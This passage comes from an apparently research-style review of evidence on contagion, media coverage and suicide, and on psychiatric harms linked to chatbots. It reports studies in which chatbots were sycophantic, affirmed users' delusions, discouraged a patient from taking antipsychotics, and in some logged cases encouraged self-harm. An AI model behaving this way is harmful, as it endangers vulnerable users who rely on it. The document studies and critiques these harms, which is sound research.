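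Researchers disagree about how general the problem is. Weiss and colleagues (2005) re-examined the cited studies, pooled the results of dozens of treatment trials, and found little support for the idea that group treatment usually makes antisocial youths worse. Dodge, Dishion and Lansford (2006) argued that peers can reduce a programme's benefit without making it harmful overall, and that the danger is greatest in early adolescence and in poorly supervised groups. The two positions are compatible because the first compares group treatment with no treatment, while the second compares it with the same treatment without the other teenagers. Dishion's trial did not include a one-to-one version of the course, so it cannot fully separate the effect of the peers from that of the lessons. It is decent evidence that gathering troubled adolescents can spread harmful behaviour, but poor evidence that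 this normally happens.

### How far off observational estimates are

*Distinguishing influence-based contagion from homophily-driven diffusion in dynamic networks* (Aral, Muchnik and Sundararajan, 2009) estimates part of the error that homophily causes. Its data cover 27.4 million users of Yahoo's instant messenger and include the day on which any of them adopted Yahoo! Go, a new mobile service, in the five months after its launch in July 2007.

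Adoption looked contagious because the percentage of adopters among a person's contacts was five times higher for adopters than for non-adopters, and friends tended to adopt within two days of each other. Aral and colleagues first compared people with an adopter friend to randomly chosen people without one, a method similar to the shuffling test in the Framingham research. In the first fortnightly comparison, those with an adopter friend were nine times as likely to adopt.

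They then replaced the random comparison group with a matched one. They calculated each user's probability of having an adopter friend (the propensity score) from 46 characteristics, including age, location, phone use and the kinds of web page the user read. They matched each user who had such a friend with one who was equally likely to have one but did not. With matching, the ratio fell from nine to about three. For people with four or more adopter friends, the random comparison gave an estimate seven times as high as the matched one. Among users with an adopter friend, influence could account for at most 49.8% of adoptions.

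That figure is an upper limit, because matching accounts only for recorded traits and traits closely tied to them. Because the study was not an experiment, it could not measure how much homophily remained. Eckles and Bakshy (2017) could measure this in *Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects*, because Facebook had run a very large experiment on the behaviour they studied. For a small random sample of user-link pairs, Facebook hid from the user's News Feed any story saying that a friend had shared the link. Users shared the link 0.130% of the time when they saw such a story and 0.019% of the time when Facebook hid it, a relative risk of 6.8.

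Eckles and Bakshy then replaced the experimental control group with ordinary unexposed users, the comparison group an observational study would have to use. They repeated the analysis several times, adding more information about each user each time.

| Comparison | Relative risk | Excess over the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised experiment | 6.8 | – |
| Unexposed users, no adjustment | 28.5 | 320% |
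| Adjusted for age and sex | 22.5 | 231% |
| Adjusted for age, sex and past sharing from the same website | 8.9 | 31% |
| Adjusted for some 3,700 variables, mostly past sharing from other websites | 7.4 | 10% |

Adjusting for age and sex, as health surveys most often do, removed very little of the bias. Adjusting for a person's closely related past behaviour removed much more, which is encouraging for anyone with access to detailed logs. However, this worked poorly for links to websites that few people had shared before, where every observational method stayed far from the truth. Eckles and Bakshy therefore warn against relying on such adjustment for rare or new behaviours, and a first episode of self-harm is both rare and new for the person concerned.

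The size of the error also depends on the measure. The difference in risk was 0.111 percentage points in the experiment and 0.126 in the unadjusted comparison, which is only 13% too high. The error in the relative risk is much larger because its denominator, the rate without exposure, is tiny, and the ordinary users' rate was less than a quarter of the true one. Researchers studying a rare harm will have the same problem, and they usually report relative risk.

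Observational studies can also underestimate contagion. Kremer and Levy looked at students who had chosen their own roommates, and among these men a roommate's drinking had no visible effect on grades. These friends may have already harmed each other's grades in high school, and the analysis would hide that harm because it controls for high-school grades. Observational estimates of contagion are probably too high more often than too low, but a null result from such a study does not prove that there is no harm. The same caution applies to *The co-evolution of social networks and health-related behaviors in university students* (2026), which attributes 56.8% of friends' similarity in smoking and 64.7% of their similarity in drinking to contagion. The drinking figure agrees in direction with the roommate experiments, but they provide much less support for the smoking figure.

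### How much depends on a human peer

None of these experiments involved a chatbot, and they differ in how much of the effect a chatbot could reproduce. The spread of drinking between roommates probably depends most on a person being there, because a roommate brings beer into the room and goes along to fraternity parties. Kremer and Levy suspect that the roommate also makes drinking seem acceptable, which a chatbot could do too.

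In Dishion's groups, teenagers rewarded each other with approval. A chatbot that mirrors its user also gives approval, and at any hour, but it has no social standing with the user's classmates, and we can't tell from the trials whether its approval would matter as much. Haeffel and Hames's result seems easier to apply to chatbots, because a way of interpreting setbacks can pass through conversation alone, though the students they studied also saw how their roommates lived.

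In online experiments, influence requires less involvement from the other person. *Direct and Indirect Influence on Likes in Social Media* (2026) summarises a randomised experiment by Centola in which people in a purpose-built online network were more likely to adopt a health-related behaviour when more of their neighbours had adopted it. Participants did not know these neighbours and learned of their choices through automatic messages. They had to believe that other people were acting, but nobody had to be present, so such results are relevant to social bots (later experiments place bots among people to test this). In the Facebook experiment, the hidden story contained both a friend's name and the link itself. Some users would have shared the link wherever they saw it, so part of the effect did not depend on the friend, and the experiment cannot separate that part from the friend's influence.

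The spillover claim does not have this difficulty. Its second step, from the user to a friend, is between two people, so the roommate studies apply to it directly. They make spillover plausible for heavy drinking. They provide little support for spillover of self-injury, though they were probably too small to rule out a moderate effect.

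## Studies of suicide after media coverage

The roommate studies measure influence between two people. Research on newspapers and television is a closer precedent for the broadcast claim, that one source changes the behaviour of many people at once. Researchers can't randomise news coverage, so they compare the number of suicides after a widely publicised death with the number expected without the publicity.

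Later studies followed the approach of *The Influence of Suggestion on Suicide* (1974), in which the American sociologist David Phillips examined suicides that newspapers had publicised in Britain and the United States between 1947 and 1968. Phillips estimated how many suicides to expect in the month after a story by averaging the numbers for the same month a year earlier and a year later, which allows for the season and any steady trend. The actual numbers were higher, and they rose more when a story received more publicity. The rise was mainly in the area where newspapers had publicised the story. Phillips called this the Werther effect, after the hero of Goethe's 1774 novel, whose suicide some readers reportedly imitated.

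Most later studies use an interrupted time series. The researcher fits a model to the months before an event, projects it forward, and treats the gap between the projection and the actual deaths as the effect. A typical model for month *t* is

log(expected deaths) = a + bt + season + cA + dA(t − t₀),

where A is 0 before the event at t₀ and 1 afterwards. The first three terms describe what was already happening, eᶜ is the relative size of the immediate jump, and *d* lets the jump grow or fade.

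The method counts every death in the population, whether or not the person saw the coverage, so it avoids comparing users with non-users, which self-selection would distort. *13 Reasons Why Probably Increased Emergency Room Visits for Self-Harm* (Felton, 2023) sets out the two assumptions it needs instead: the model must correctly predict what would have happened without the event, and nothing else that affects the outcome may change at the same moment. Felton thinks the first assumption is almost always false to some degree, so the practical question is how large the error is.

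### Celebrity deaths

*Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 31 studies of news coverage and based its main estimates on the 20 with the lower risk of bias. After the media reported a celebrity's suicide, suicides in the general population rose by 13% (95% interval 8% to 18%), typically over about four weeks. When reports named the method, deaths by that method rose by 30% (18% to 44%). Each additional article about suicide in general was associated with a rise of 0.2%, and the interval included zero.

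The rise in total suicides suggests that the result for methods isn't only due to people who would have died anyway choosing a different method. It is harder to rule out that some deaths just came a few weeks earlier than they otherwise would have, because the review left out studies that followed deaths only over periods longer than two months.

The 13% is an average of very different results. Chance does not explain about 84% of the variation among the 14 celebrity studies, and the rise was 17% after the deaths of entertainers but 8% after those of other celebrities. Small studies that found no rise seem to be missing from the literature, so the average is probably somewhat too high. The average fell to 10% when Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues kept only one of three studies about the actor Robin Williams. The result for general reporting is less reassuring than it looks because it combines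 stories that may do harm with stories that may help, and most of the studies behind it covered only the next few days.

### The dispute over *13 Reasons Why*

On 31 March 2017, Netflix released all 13 episodes of *13 Reasons Why*, a drama about a teenage girl's suicide. *Association Between the Release of Netflix's 13 Reasons Why and Suicide Rates* (Bridge, Greenhouse and colleagues, 2020) compared American suicide rates before and after the release. Among people aged 10 to 17, the rate in April was 29% higher than expected from the earlier trend and the time of year (95% confidence interval 9% to 53%). The suicide rate among adults did not change significantly. Neither did the homicide rate, which was included as a check because a general social upheaval would probably affect both suicide and homicide.

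They had expected a larger effect among girls, but the rise was significant only among boys, at 35%. The estimate for girls was a 15% rise, with an interval from an 11% fall to a 50% rise. The rate for both sexes together was also well above the forecast in March, although the series only became available on the last day of that month. AFP's *'13 Reasons Why' linked to uptick in US adolescent suicides* (2019) quotes Netflix making a similar objection, based on increases among girls in November 2016 and March 2017.

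Bridge and colleagues also estimated that 195 more young people than expected died between April and December, with an interval of 168 to 222. This interval is too narrow. Its width would be right if 195 were a simple count of deaths, but 195 is the difference between about 1,346 actual deaths and a forecast. Chance variation in the 1,346 alone would widen the interval to roughly 123 to 267, and error in the forecast would widen it further.

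Romer (2020), in *Reanalysis of the Bridge et al. study of suicide*, was mainly concerned with error in the forecast. Suicide among American males aged 15 to 19 rose by 20% between 2016 and 2017, which Romer thought was too much for one television series to explain. The forecast used to estimate the 195 extra deaths continued the earlier trend in a straight line, but the trend among boys was curving upwards. In an invented example, deaths in four successive years number 100, 104, 112 and 124. The best-fitting straight line predicts 130 deaths for the fifth year, while a curve that fits the four numbers exactly predicts 140. If 140 people then die, that is ten more than the straight line predicts, but no more than the curve predicts.

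Romer adjusted the boys' monthly rates for a curved trend and for the tendency of neighbouring months to have similar rates. The April rise remained but was no larger than the March rise, and the increase over the three months after the release was not statistically significant. Girls' rates showed a small, non-significant rise in April and no similar rise in March.

Romer fitted the trend to all 60 months, including the nine after the release, so the trend could include part of any lasting effect of the series. The lack of a later increase is therefore weaker evidence than the equal rise in March.

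In *Formal Comment* (2020), Bridge and colleagues replied that Netflix had advertised the series to young people throughout March, so March could not serve as an unaffected month for comparison. They also objected that Romer had ignored seasonal changes in suicide rates, and suggested that boys might have identified with a male character who attempts suicide. In *Reanalysis of the effects of "13 Reasons Why"* (2020), Romer answered that a trailer was unlikely to do as much harm as the series itself. Online searches about suicide had not noticeably increased before 6 April, and discussion of the series on Twitter rose in April. Romer's argument seems better, because if the rise in March counts as an effect of advertising, a rise before the release supports the theory as well as a rise after it, and the timing can no longer be used to test the theory.

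The results also depended on which ages were studied and how long an effect was assumed to last. Niederkrotenthaler, Stack and colleagues (2019), in *Association of Increased Youth Suicides in the United States*, looked at ages 10 to 19 and found increases in both sexes, possibly larger among girls. But Romer notes that when the same study tested for a rise only in April, it found no clear effect in either sex, while boys did show one in March. The review *Towards the Influence of Media on Suicidality* lists a Canadian study that found 40 more suicides than expected in Ontario, a rise of 18%, but no increase in suicides by the method the series portrayed. It also lists a 2022 analysis by Romer, which found no effect on young people's suicides and attributed the rise among boys to the season. Romer had seen no seasonal cycle in the monthly data two years earlier, so Bridge and colleagues were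 right to insist on accounting for the seasons, even though their result still did not hold up after that adjustment.

Felton measured a different outcome instead of changing the model, counting emergency visits for self-harm in a large national sample of hospitals because girls harm themselves far more often than they die by suicide. In April 2017, girls aged 10 to 19 made about 10,460 such visits, which was 1,297, or 14% (6.5% to 23%), more than predicted. Boys and middle-aged adults showed no comparable rise. The excess lasted two months, about as long as people discussed the series on social media. The method shown in the series accounted for an unusually large share of the visits.

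To find out how often the model produced false positives, Felton applied it to 61 earlier months in which no series had appeared. The number of visits fell outside the 95% prediction interval in seven of them, including the month of Robin Williams's death. About three would be expected, so the intervals are somewhat too narrow, but none of the 61 months had as large an excess as April 2017. A difference-in-differences analysis, which compared the change among girls with the change in other groups, gave weaker evidence, because its April estimate was near the 95th percentile of ordinary monthly fluctuations, a size expected about once in 20 months.

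The figures on deaths do not establish that the series caused any deaths, but Felton's study is fairly good evidence that it increased self-harm among girls. Felton states that the study measures the effect of the series' release, not of watching it, so the estimate combines the direct effect on viewers with any spillover to people who did not watch.

### Protective coverage and reporting guidelines

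Stories about people who cope with a suicidal crisis may prevent suicides. Researchers call this the Papageno effect, after a character in Mozart's *The Magic Flute* who gives up his plan to die. *Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides* (Scotti Requena, Arya and colleagues, 2026) cites studies linking such stories to fewer suicides and less suicidal thinking. It also mentions that the American rapper Logic substantially increased calls to a crisis line with a song named after its telephone number.

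The same series may help some viewers and harm others. Romer describes a survey in which some vulnerable viewers who finished the second season of *13 Reasons Why* were less suicidal afterwards than people who had not watched it, while vulnerable viewers who stopped partway did worse. The contrast could be due to differences that already existed between those who finished and those who stopped. If the series did have both effects, a national death rate would show only the net effect.

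Reporting guidelines ask journalists not to describe methods or sensationalise deaths, and to tell readers where to find help. Scotti Requena and colleagues pooled 15 studies from 11 countries and found that the share of reports that left out the method rose by about a third after guidelines came out. Only three of the studies measured suicides, and their pooled estimate was a 3% fall, with an interval from a 16% fall to an 11% rise. The largest fall followed Austria's 1987 guidelines and was clearest in regions where the media worked closely with the people who wrote them. But the Austrian study compared the 17 years before the guidelines with the 18 years after, and much else changed in that time. The case for guidelines rests mainly on evidence that some coverage does harm, since few studies have tested whether guidelines save lives.

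### Why researchers accepted the evidence without a trial

Domaradzki's *The Werther Effect, the Papageno Effect or No Effect* (2021) reviews 108 papers and concludes that most of the research points to a causal effect of coverage on suicide. Even Romer does not doubt the effect in general, and Wilson Quarterly's *Coverage that Kills* describes a 2006 study in which Romer and two colleagues found contagion from news reports in six American cities.

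Nobody had run a randomised trial with deaths as the outcome. Several patterns persuaded researchers that media coverage can cause suicides, because other explanations cannot easily produce them all together. Suicides rose within days or weeks of a story, too abruptly for a slow social trend to explain. They rose more where and when there was more publicity, and an economic downturn would not be expected to follow newspaper coverage from region to region. The people who died often resembled the person in the story in nationality, age or sex, or used the same method. Any one rise might be a coincidence, but the studies that Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues reviewed came from more than a dozen countries in Asia, Europe, North America and Australasia.

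The rise in boys' deaths after *13 Reasons Why* fits these patterns poorly, because it began too early and the main character is a girl. The rise in girls' emergency visits fits them much better.

### Whether chatbots could leave the same traces

A jump at a particular time is the hardest pattern to look for with chatbots. Millions of people read about a celebrity's death in the same week, whereas people take up chatbots over several years and talk to them whenever they like. Only outages, bans and changes to a model provide a common date on which to look for a jump.

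A slow effect would also be hard to distinguish from the trend. Before April 2017, an average of 116 Americans aged 10 to 17 died by suicide each month. Chance alone would typically move the monthly count by up to 18% in either direction. If a fifth of young people used chatbots for emotional support, and this raised their risk by half, total deaths would rise by only 10%. Over a year, the chance variation shrinks to about 5%, but the estimated effect then depends on the shape of the assumed trend, as it did in the dispute between Romer and Bridge.

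Other changes in the same years make it even harder to tell whether chatbots affected suicide rates. Scientific American's *Young adult suicide rates dropped after U.S. launched 988 hotline* reports on a study of the US crisis line, which moved to a three-digit number in July 2022. By the end of 2024, there had been over 4,300 fewer suicides among people aged 15 to 34 than forecast, a difference of 11%. ChatGPT came out four months after the new number, so a careless analyst could use the same national figures to credit chatbots with the fall. The study found a larger fall (18%) in the ten states where use of the line grew most than in the ten where it grew least (11%), but an outside expert told Scientific American that the first group may also have been investing more in prevention generally.

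Chatbot companies can measure exposure far more precisely than Phillips could, because their records show how long each person talked and about what. But users decide how long they talk to a chatbot, so more harm among heavy users could mean that people already in difficulty talk to chatbots more. A link between exposure and harm is more convincing when the people at risk don't choose their exposure, as with news coverage, where editors decide how much publicity a death receives.

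Matching is much weaker evidence of influence when a chatbot mirrors its user, because the chatbot will resemble the user whether or not it influences them. The girl in *13 Reasons Why* was the same for every viewer, so researchers could predict who would identify with her and which method they might copy. Matching would be more informative if many people talked to the same fixed character, or if many unconnected users took up the same unusual behaviour after a chatbot had introduced it.

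Researchers could still repeat a study in several countries, since companies launch products and features in different places at different times. This would help most if use rose quickly after each launch and the launch dates were unrelated to local trends in self-harm. A simultaneous worldwide release gives researchers only one date to study.

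## Case reports, chat records and tests of what chatbots say

National statistics are unlikely to reveal a moderate effect of chatbots, so researchers have started with individual cases, as doctors do when they suspect that a new drug is harmful. Four collections and a few clinical reports now describe people who came to harm while using chatbots. The contents of each collection depend heavily on how its compilers found their cases.

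### How researchers found the cases

In the largest search, a group led by the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard examined the records of 53,974 patients of one Danish region's psychiatric services. The researchers searched more than 10 million clinical notes from September 2022 to June 2025 for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings, and found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two of the researchers read these notes and agreed that chatbot use might have harmed 38 patients. The problem was delusions in 11 of these patients, suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six and an eating disorder in five. The notes also described 32 patients who seemed to use chatbots constructively, for example as company or to understand their symptoms.

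The 38 patients are 0.07% of the 54,000, but this percentage doesn't measure how often chatbots cause harm. The count could be too low, because staff did not routinely ask about chatbots and a case appears only if somebody mentioned one and a clinician wrote it down. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard calls the 38 cases the tip of the iceberg, and attributes part of the increase over time to growing awareness among staff. The count could also be too high, because it could include patients whose delusions were about a chatbot and patients who had asked one about suicide methods. Some of them would probably have been just as ill without it. Psychiatrists were describing delusions about machines in 1919, and people who already want to die may look for information elsewhere.

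The Human Line Project, a support group for people who believe that chatbots have harmed them, collects reports through a form on its website. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed 185 of these reports, 95 from users and 90 from relatives, partners and others. Clinicians judged that 102 described delusions, and in 50 of those the chatbot had reportedly supported the false beliefs. Eleven reports mentioned suicidal thoughts, and four, all second-hand, described a death by suicide.

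Everyone who filled in the form already blamed a chatbot, so the reports cannot show how often chatbots help people, or how often similar breakdowns happen without one. The reports also give incomplete information about people's earlier health. Of those who reported on themselves, 55% had a psychiatric diagnosis, compared with 9% in the second-hand reports, but the second-hand form did not ask about diagnoses. The overall figure of 32% with a diagnosis is therefore probably too low, and makes it look as though chatbots mostly harmed people who had been well.

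Newspapers select cases even more strongly. For *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, Chung, Bernier and Hudon (2026) searched Google News, read the first 100 results for each query and kept 71 articles about 36 cases. Of the 61 articles with a clearly coded outcome, 35 reported a suicide. These are counts of articles, so a death reported in ten of them counts ten times. Of the 45 articles with recorded information on legal action, 42 mentioned lawsuits. A lawsuit gives journalists documents and a ready-made story, which favours cases where somebody died and the family blames the company. Only four of the 71 articles mentioned any explanation other than the chatbot, and only one relied mainly on police or medical records.

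The harm most often reported depends on how the cases were collected. Delusions are the most common among psychiatric patients and in the support group's reports, while suicide is the most common in the news. These collections are useful for deciding which harms to study, but they cannot be used to rank those harms by frequency. Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* that media reports and lawsuits neither represent users in general nor establish causes.

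### Nineteen chat logs

A chat log is more reliable than a memory of a conversation. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) obtained the logs of 19 people who said that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically, either from the people themselves or their families. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Some of the logs came through the Human Line Project, so the same people may appear among the 185 reports, and the two studies should not count as independent confirmation of each other.

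Moore and colleagues left out logs that were not in English, were hard to process or showed no sign of delusions. The study can therefore describe how delusional conversations develop, but not how common they are. There were too many messages to read by hand, so the team used a language model to check each one for 28 features, such as a chatbot claiming to be conscious. In a test sample, the model agreed with the majority of human readers 78% of the time.

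Two researchers read all 81 user messages that the model had flagged for suicidal thoughts, and confirmed 69. This removed false alarms but could not recover messages the model had missed. After these 69 messages, the chatbot acknowledged the user's feelings in 66% of cases and discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56%. It encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 10%, or about seven cases. The paper gives two conflicting figures for how often chatbots encouraged users who wrote about violence towards others, 33% and 17%. One of the 19 users died by suicide.

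The study has no comparison group. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, meaning that they flattered the user or agreed too readily. To find out whether this contributed to the harm, researchers would need chat logs from similar people who came to no harm. If chatbots were just as sycophantic with them, sycophancy alone could not explain why these 19 people came to harm and the others did not.

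Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used the same 19 users' logs to test whether the chatbots merely repeated delusions that would have grown anyway. Their model predicts each message from the messages before it. In simplified form, the equation for the user is

log-odds that the user's next message is delusional = a + b₁C + b₂U,

where C and U add up the earlier delusional messages from the chatbot and the user. Each message counts most at first and then fades at a rate estimated from the data. A similar equation predicts the chatbot's messages.

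A version without any influence from chatbot to user (b₁ = 0) fitted the logs much worse. At full strength, a delusional message from the chatbot multiplied by about 3.5 the odds that the user's next message would be delusional. For a typical user in the sample with no other recent delusional messages, that would raise the probability from about 5% to 15%. Users influenced chatbots much more strongly at first, but this influence faded faster, and after about two turns the chatbots' influence on users was stronger. The chatbots' own earlier messages had the longest-lasting influence on their later ones.

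Statisticians call this relationship Granger causality, which means that one series of events helps predict another better than the second series' own past does alone. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that it does not prove cause and effect, because confounding could also produce it. For example, a user who has not slept for three days may write stranger messages every hour whatever the chatbot replies.

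Mirroring makes the result harder to interpret. The model records only whether each user message was labelled delusional, and human readers judged that about a third of the messages with that label were not. The chatbot, however, responds to everything the user wrote. Its reply therefore gives extra information about the user's state of mind, and would help to predict the user's next message even if the user ignored it. The logs are good evidence that delusions persist in these conversations, but weaker evidence that the chatbots deepened them. An experiment could distinguish deepening from mirroring, but Mehta and colleagues consider it unethical to manipulate a chatbot's behaviour towards people at risk of delusions.

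### How many deaths would follow by coincidence

Chatbots have so many users that large numbers of them will die by suicide soon after a conversation, even if chatbots do no harm at all. The World Health Organization (WHO) put the worldwide suicide rate in 2021 at 8.9 per 100,000 people, according to UN News (2025). IASP's *New WHO Suicide Data Reaffirms Urgent Need for Global Prevention Efforts* (2025) explains that this rate is age-standardised, meaning that WHO adjusted it to a standard mix of ages. Dividing the estimated 727,000 deaths by a world population of about 7.9 billion gives an unadjusted rate of 9.2, so 9 is a reasonable round figure. Among a billion users, the expected number of deaths is

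1,000,000,000 × 9/100,000 = 90,000 a year,

or about 1,700 a week.

The true number depends on who the users are. Regional rates range from 4.0 per 100,000 in the Eastern Mediterranean to 11.5 in Africa, which would give between 40,000 and 115,000 deaths a year. WHO's *Suicide data* reports that countries with about 61% of the world's suicides lack good death records, so their rates come from statistical models. It also reports that many suicides probably go unrecorded.

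Most of these people would not have discussed suicide with a chatbot, but if one in 50 had, the police or the family could find such a conversation after 1,800 deaths a year. Newspapers have reported 36 cases, not all of them deaths, which is far fewer than could occur by coincidence.

Chatbots could still be dangerous. If they raised their users' risk of suicide by 5%, an extra 4,500 people in a billion would die each year, and nobody could distinguish those deaths from the other 90,000 by collecting cases. The calculation also explains only why a death might follow a conversation, not why a chatbot wrote something dangerous in it.

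OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) includes a figure that is easy to misread in the opposite direction. It estimated that 0.15% of people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* calculated that this was 1.2 million people a week, based on the roughly 800 million weekly users at the time.

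The estimate describes what people write, and depends on software that looks for rare conversations among an enormous number of ordinary ones. OpenAI compares this to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose that 1,000 in every million users write about suicidal plans, and that the software finds 900 of them. If it also wrongly flags 0.06% of the other users, about 600 people, it flags 1,500 in a million, or 0.15%, and 40% of those are false alarms. OpenAI has not published the error rates needed to replace these invented numbers, and it warns that small changes in measurement can change its estimates considerably.

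Even if OpenAI's estimate of 1.2 million people were exact, it would not measure harm. At the worldwide rate, about 1,400 of 800 million people would die by suicide in a week. WHO suggests that there may be more than 20 attempts for each adult death, which would mean some 28,000 attempts. If the 1.2 million included everyone who made those attempts, they would make up only about 2% of it. The estimate does not show whether the other 98% felt better or worse after the conversation, or whether they turned to ChatGPT because they were already in despair. It also can't be multiplied by 52 to give a yearly total, because the same people may be counted in more than one week.

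### Judging a single case

People also fall ill by coincidence after taking medicines, and drug-safety experts have developed rules for judging such cases. They call a reported case a *suspected* adverse reaction because a report indicates only a potential link, as *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* explains. One widely used system comes from WHO and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden. *Large Language Models for World Health Organization–Uppsala Monitoring Centre Drug–Adverse Event Causality* lists its main considerations: whether the timing fits, whether the drug could plausibly have such an effect, whether something else could explain it, and what happened when the patient stopped or restarted the drug. The Naranjo algorithm, a scored questionnaire, also covers whether the reaction changed with the dose. These methods make judgements somewhat more systematic, but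 *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* notes that results still vary between assessors.

*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a British case in which a man in his thirties with no psychiatric history took several recreational drugs at an event. Over the following week he hardly slept, became manic and believed that his brain had been perfected. He also talked at length with ChatGPT, which affirmed his grandiose beliefs and discouraged him from taking the antipsychotic doctors had prescribed. Doctors detained him in hospital, and he recovered over the following weeks.

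The timing is consistent with the chatbot being the cause, but it fits the drugs at least as well. He improved when the hospital barred him from using ChatGPT, but he had also stopped taking recreational drugs, started on the antipsychotic and begun to sleep, so it is unclear which change helped. Shah and Morrin think the drugs were the more likely cause and call any contribution from the chatbot speculative. Under the WHO system, the case could hardly rank above "possible", the category for a reaction that another cause could also explain.

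It seems easier to show that the chatbot influenced his refusal of the antipsychotic, because he told doctors that its advice had affected his decision. However, he refused the same medicine again several weeks later, after his care plan had restricted his use of chatbots, so he may have been inclined to refuse it anyway.

A log with dates and times makes the order of events clearer, but it rarely rules out other causes. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who arrived at hospital with delusions of grandeur. Her parents found thousands of messages between her and a chatbot, beginning three months earlier, in which the chatbot suggested that she had supernatural powers. This order of events is consistent with the chatbot having contributed to her delusions. But she also had a mild fever, cold symptoms, a week without sleep and fluctuating confusion, so doctors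 had to investigate a physical illness. A log can also make a problem seem to begin later than it did, because people may have a thought long before they mention it to the chatbot.

Checking whether a problem eases when exposure stops and returns when it restarts is useful for a rash, but not for a death. With delusions or drug misuse, an investigator may be able to find breaks from the chatbot in the user's log and check whether the problem eased during them. But people choose when to take breaks, and they may stop because they are already getting better or return because they are getting worse.

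Dose is even harder to judge, because users decide how much they talk to a chatbot and may talk more when they are already ill. The number of messages is also a crude measure, since messages about spreadsheets are a different exposure from messages about life being pointless. Each reply depends on what the user has just written, so people in a worse state receive different replies from the same chatbot.

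A complete chat log preserves the whole exposure and the person's responses to it. No evidence in a drug case is as complete, though a blood test can show that a drug was present. From the log, an investigator can see who first raised an idea, whether the chatbot argued against it, and whether the user later gave the chatbot's words as a reason for acting. Logs are therefore very important in lawsuits such as the one over the death of 16-year-old Adam Raine.

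The evidence is strongest when the behaviour is unusual and the chatbot introduced it. Shah and Morrin mention an earlier report of a patient who became psychotic after swallowing a toxic substance that a chatbot had reportedly suggested. If a complete log showed that the patient had never considered the substance, that the chatbot proposed it and that the patient then took it, coincidence would be a poor explanation. Most harmful behaviour is less distinctive. People think of suicide or heavy drinking without any suggestion from a chatbot, so finding the idea in both the log and the person's life is much weaker evidence of where it came from.

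Logs can also record what a person told nobody else. *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports on a 29-year-old woman who died after telling the chatbot about suicidal thoughts she had hidden from her therapist, her parents and her best friend. The log is valuable evidence of her state of mind, but it does not show whether the chatbot replaced a conversation that might have saved her or whether she would never have been willing to tell anyone else.

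An investigator with a log can also send the same messages to another model. The man in Shah and Morrin's case did this with one of his own prompts and got a reply advising him to see a doctor. Such a test helps to show what a better-designed chatbot would have written, but not what he would have done after reading it. The result is also less reliable if the log is incomplete. Moore and colleagues warn that logs often leave out part of a user's history, and Shah and Morrin could not rule out that a separate chat had influenced ChatGPT's replies.

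### Tests with invented users

In an audit, researchers write to chatbots as if they were users in distress and grade the replies. They can send every chatbot the same messages, which is impossible with logs donated by real users. *Generative AI Chatbot Responses to Suicide and Self-Harm* (Kelly, Franz and colleagues, 2026) reviews 29 papers on how chatbots respond to people at risk, 20 of which were only audits. The chatbots were generally supportive and seldom gave overtly harmful answers unless researchers tried to get around their safeguards. They did worst when the signs of risk were ambiguous or moderate.

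In September 2026, Nepal, Heo and colleagues published *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, an audit of how 17 chatbots respond when a user turns down help. They ran 2,550 scripted conversations, each beginning with one of 15 clinician-written statements that ranged from a passive wish to be dead to an intention to act. Whenever the chatbot recommended outside help, the scripted user refused it, up to ten times, and then changed the subject to medieval history.

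All the chatbots recommended outside help, and in 99.7% of conversations they did so in the first reply. They differed in how long they kept recommending it when the user refused. Claude Opus 5.5 continued through an average of 0.01 refusals, and Gemini 3.7 Flash through 9.94. In all five cases where Nepal and colleagues could compare two versions of a chatbot, the newer one stopped sooner. Chatbots that stopped sooner also tended to present themselves as the user's source of support. Only 2% of the replies that urged outside help included a question about what was stopping the user from seeking it.

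Ranking the chatbots by persistence would give a different order from ranking them by how often they asked about the user's safety. The four Claude models rarely repeated the recommendation after a refusal, but they asked about safety in nearly every reply at that stage. Gemini 3.7 Flash repeated the recommendation almost every time, but after the change of subject it asked about safety in only 0.7% of its replies. Nepal and colleagues say it is still unclear how persistent a chatbot should be. The quality of a reply is a surrogate outcome, something easier to measure than the harm itself, and nobody has established which kind of reply makes a suicidal person safer.

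Results also depend on the script. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports on research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but often failed to refer users to help, almost the opposite of the 99.7% result. The wording may explain some of the difference, since Nepal and colleagues' scripts opened with clear statements and Kelly and colleagues found that chatbots do worse with hints. The scripted user also refused in the same words every time, whereas real users may soften, explain themselves or change their minds.

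Short scripts may also miss changes that develop over weeks. Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Chatbots Accommodate*, analysed about 47,000 turns of real conversation, some from 110 people who talked to GPT-4.1 every week for four weeks. Over that time, the model asked distressed users fewer and fewer follow-up questions. *DelusionEval* (2026) calls for tests based on long, realistic conversations with vulnerable people.

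An audit with good scripts can estimate how often a chatbot gives a dangerous reply, which helps a company decide whether to release the chatbot. Estimating the resulting harm would also require knowing how much such a reply changes a person's risk, which an audit can't measure because its users are invented. Kelly and colleagues therefore call for studies that follow up real people after they talk to chatbots.

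## Surveys and follow-up studies of chatbot users

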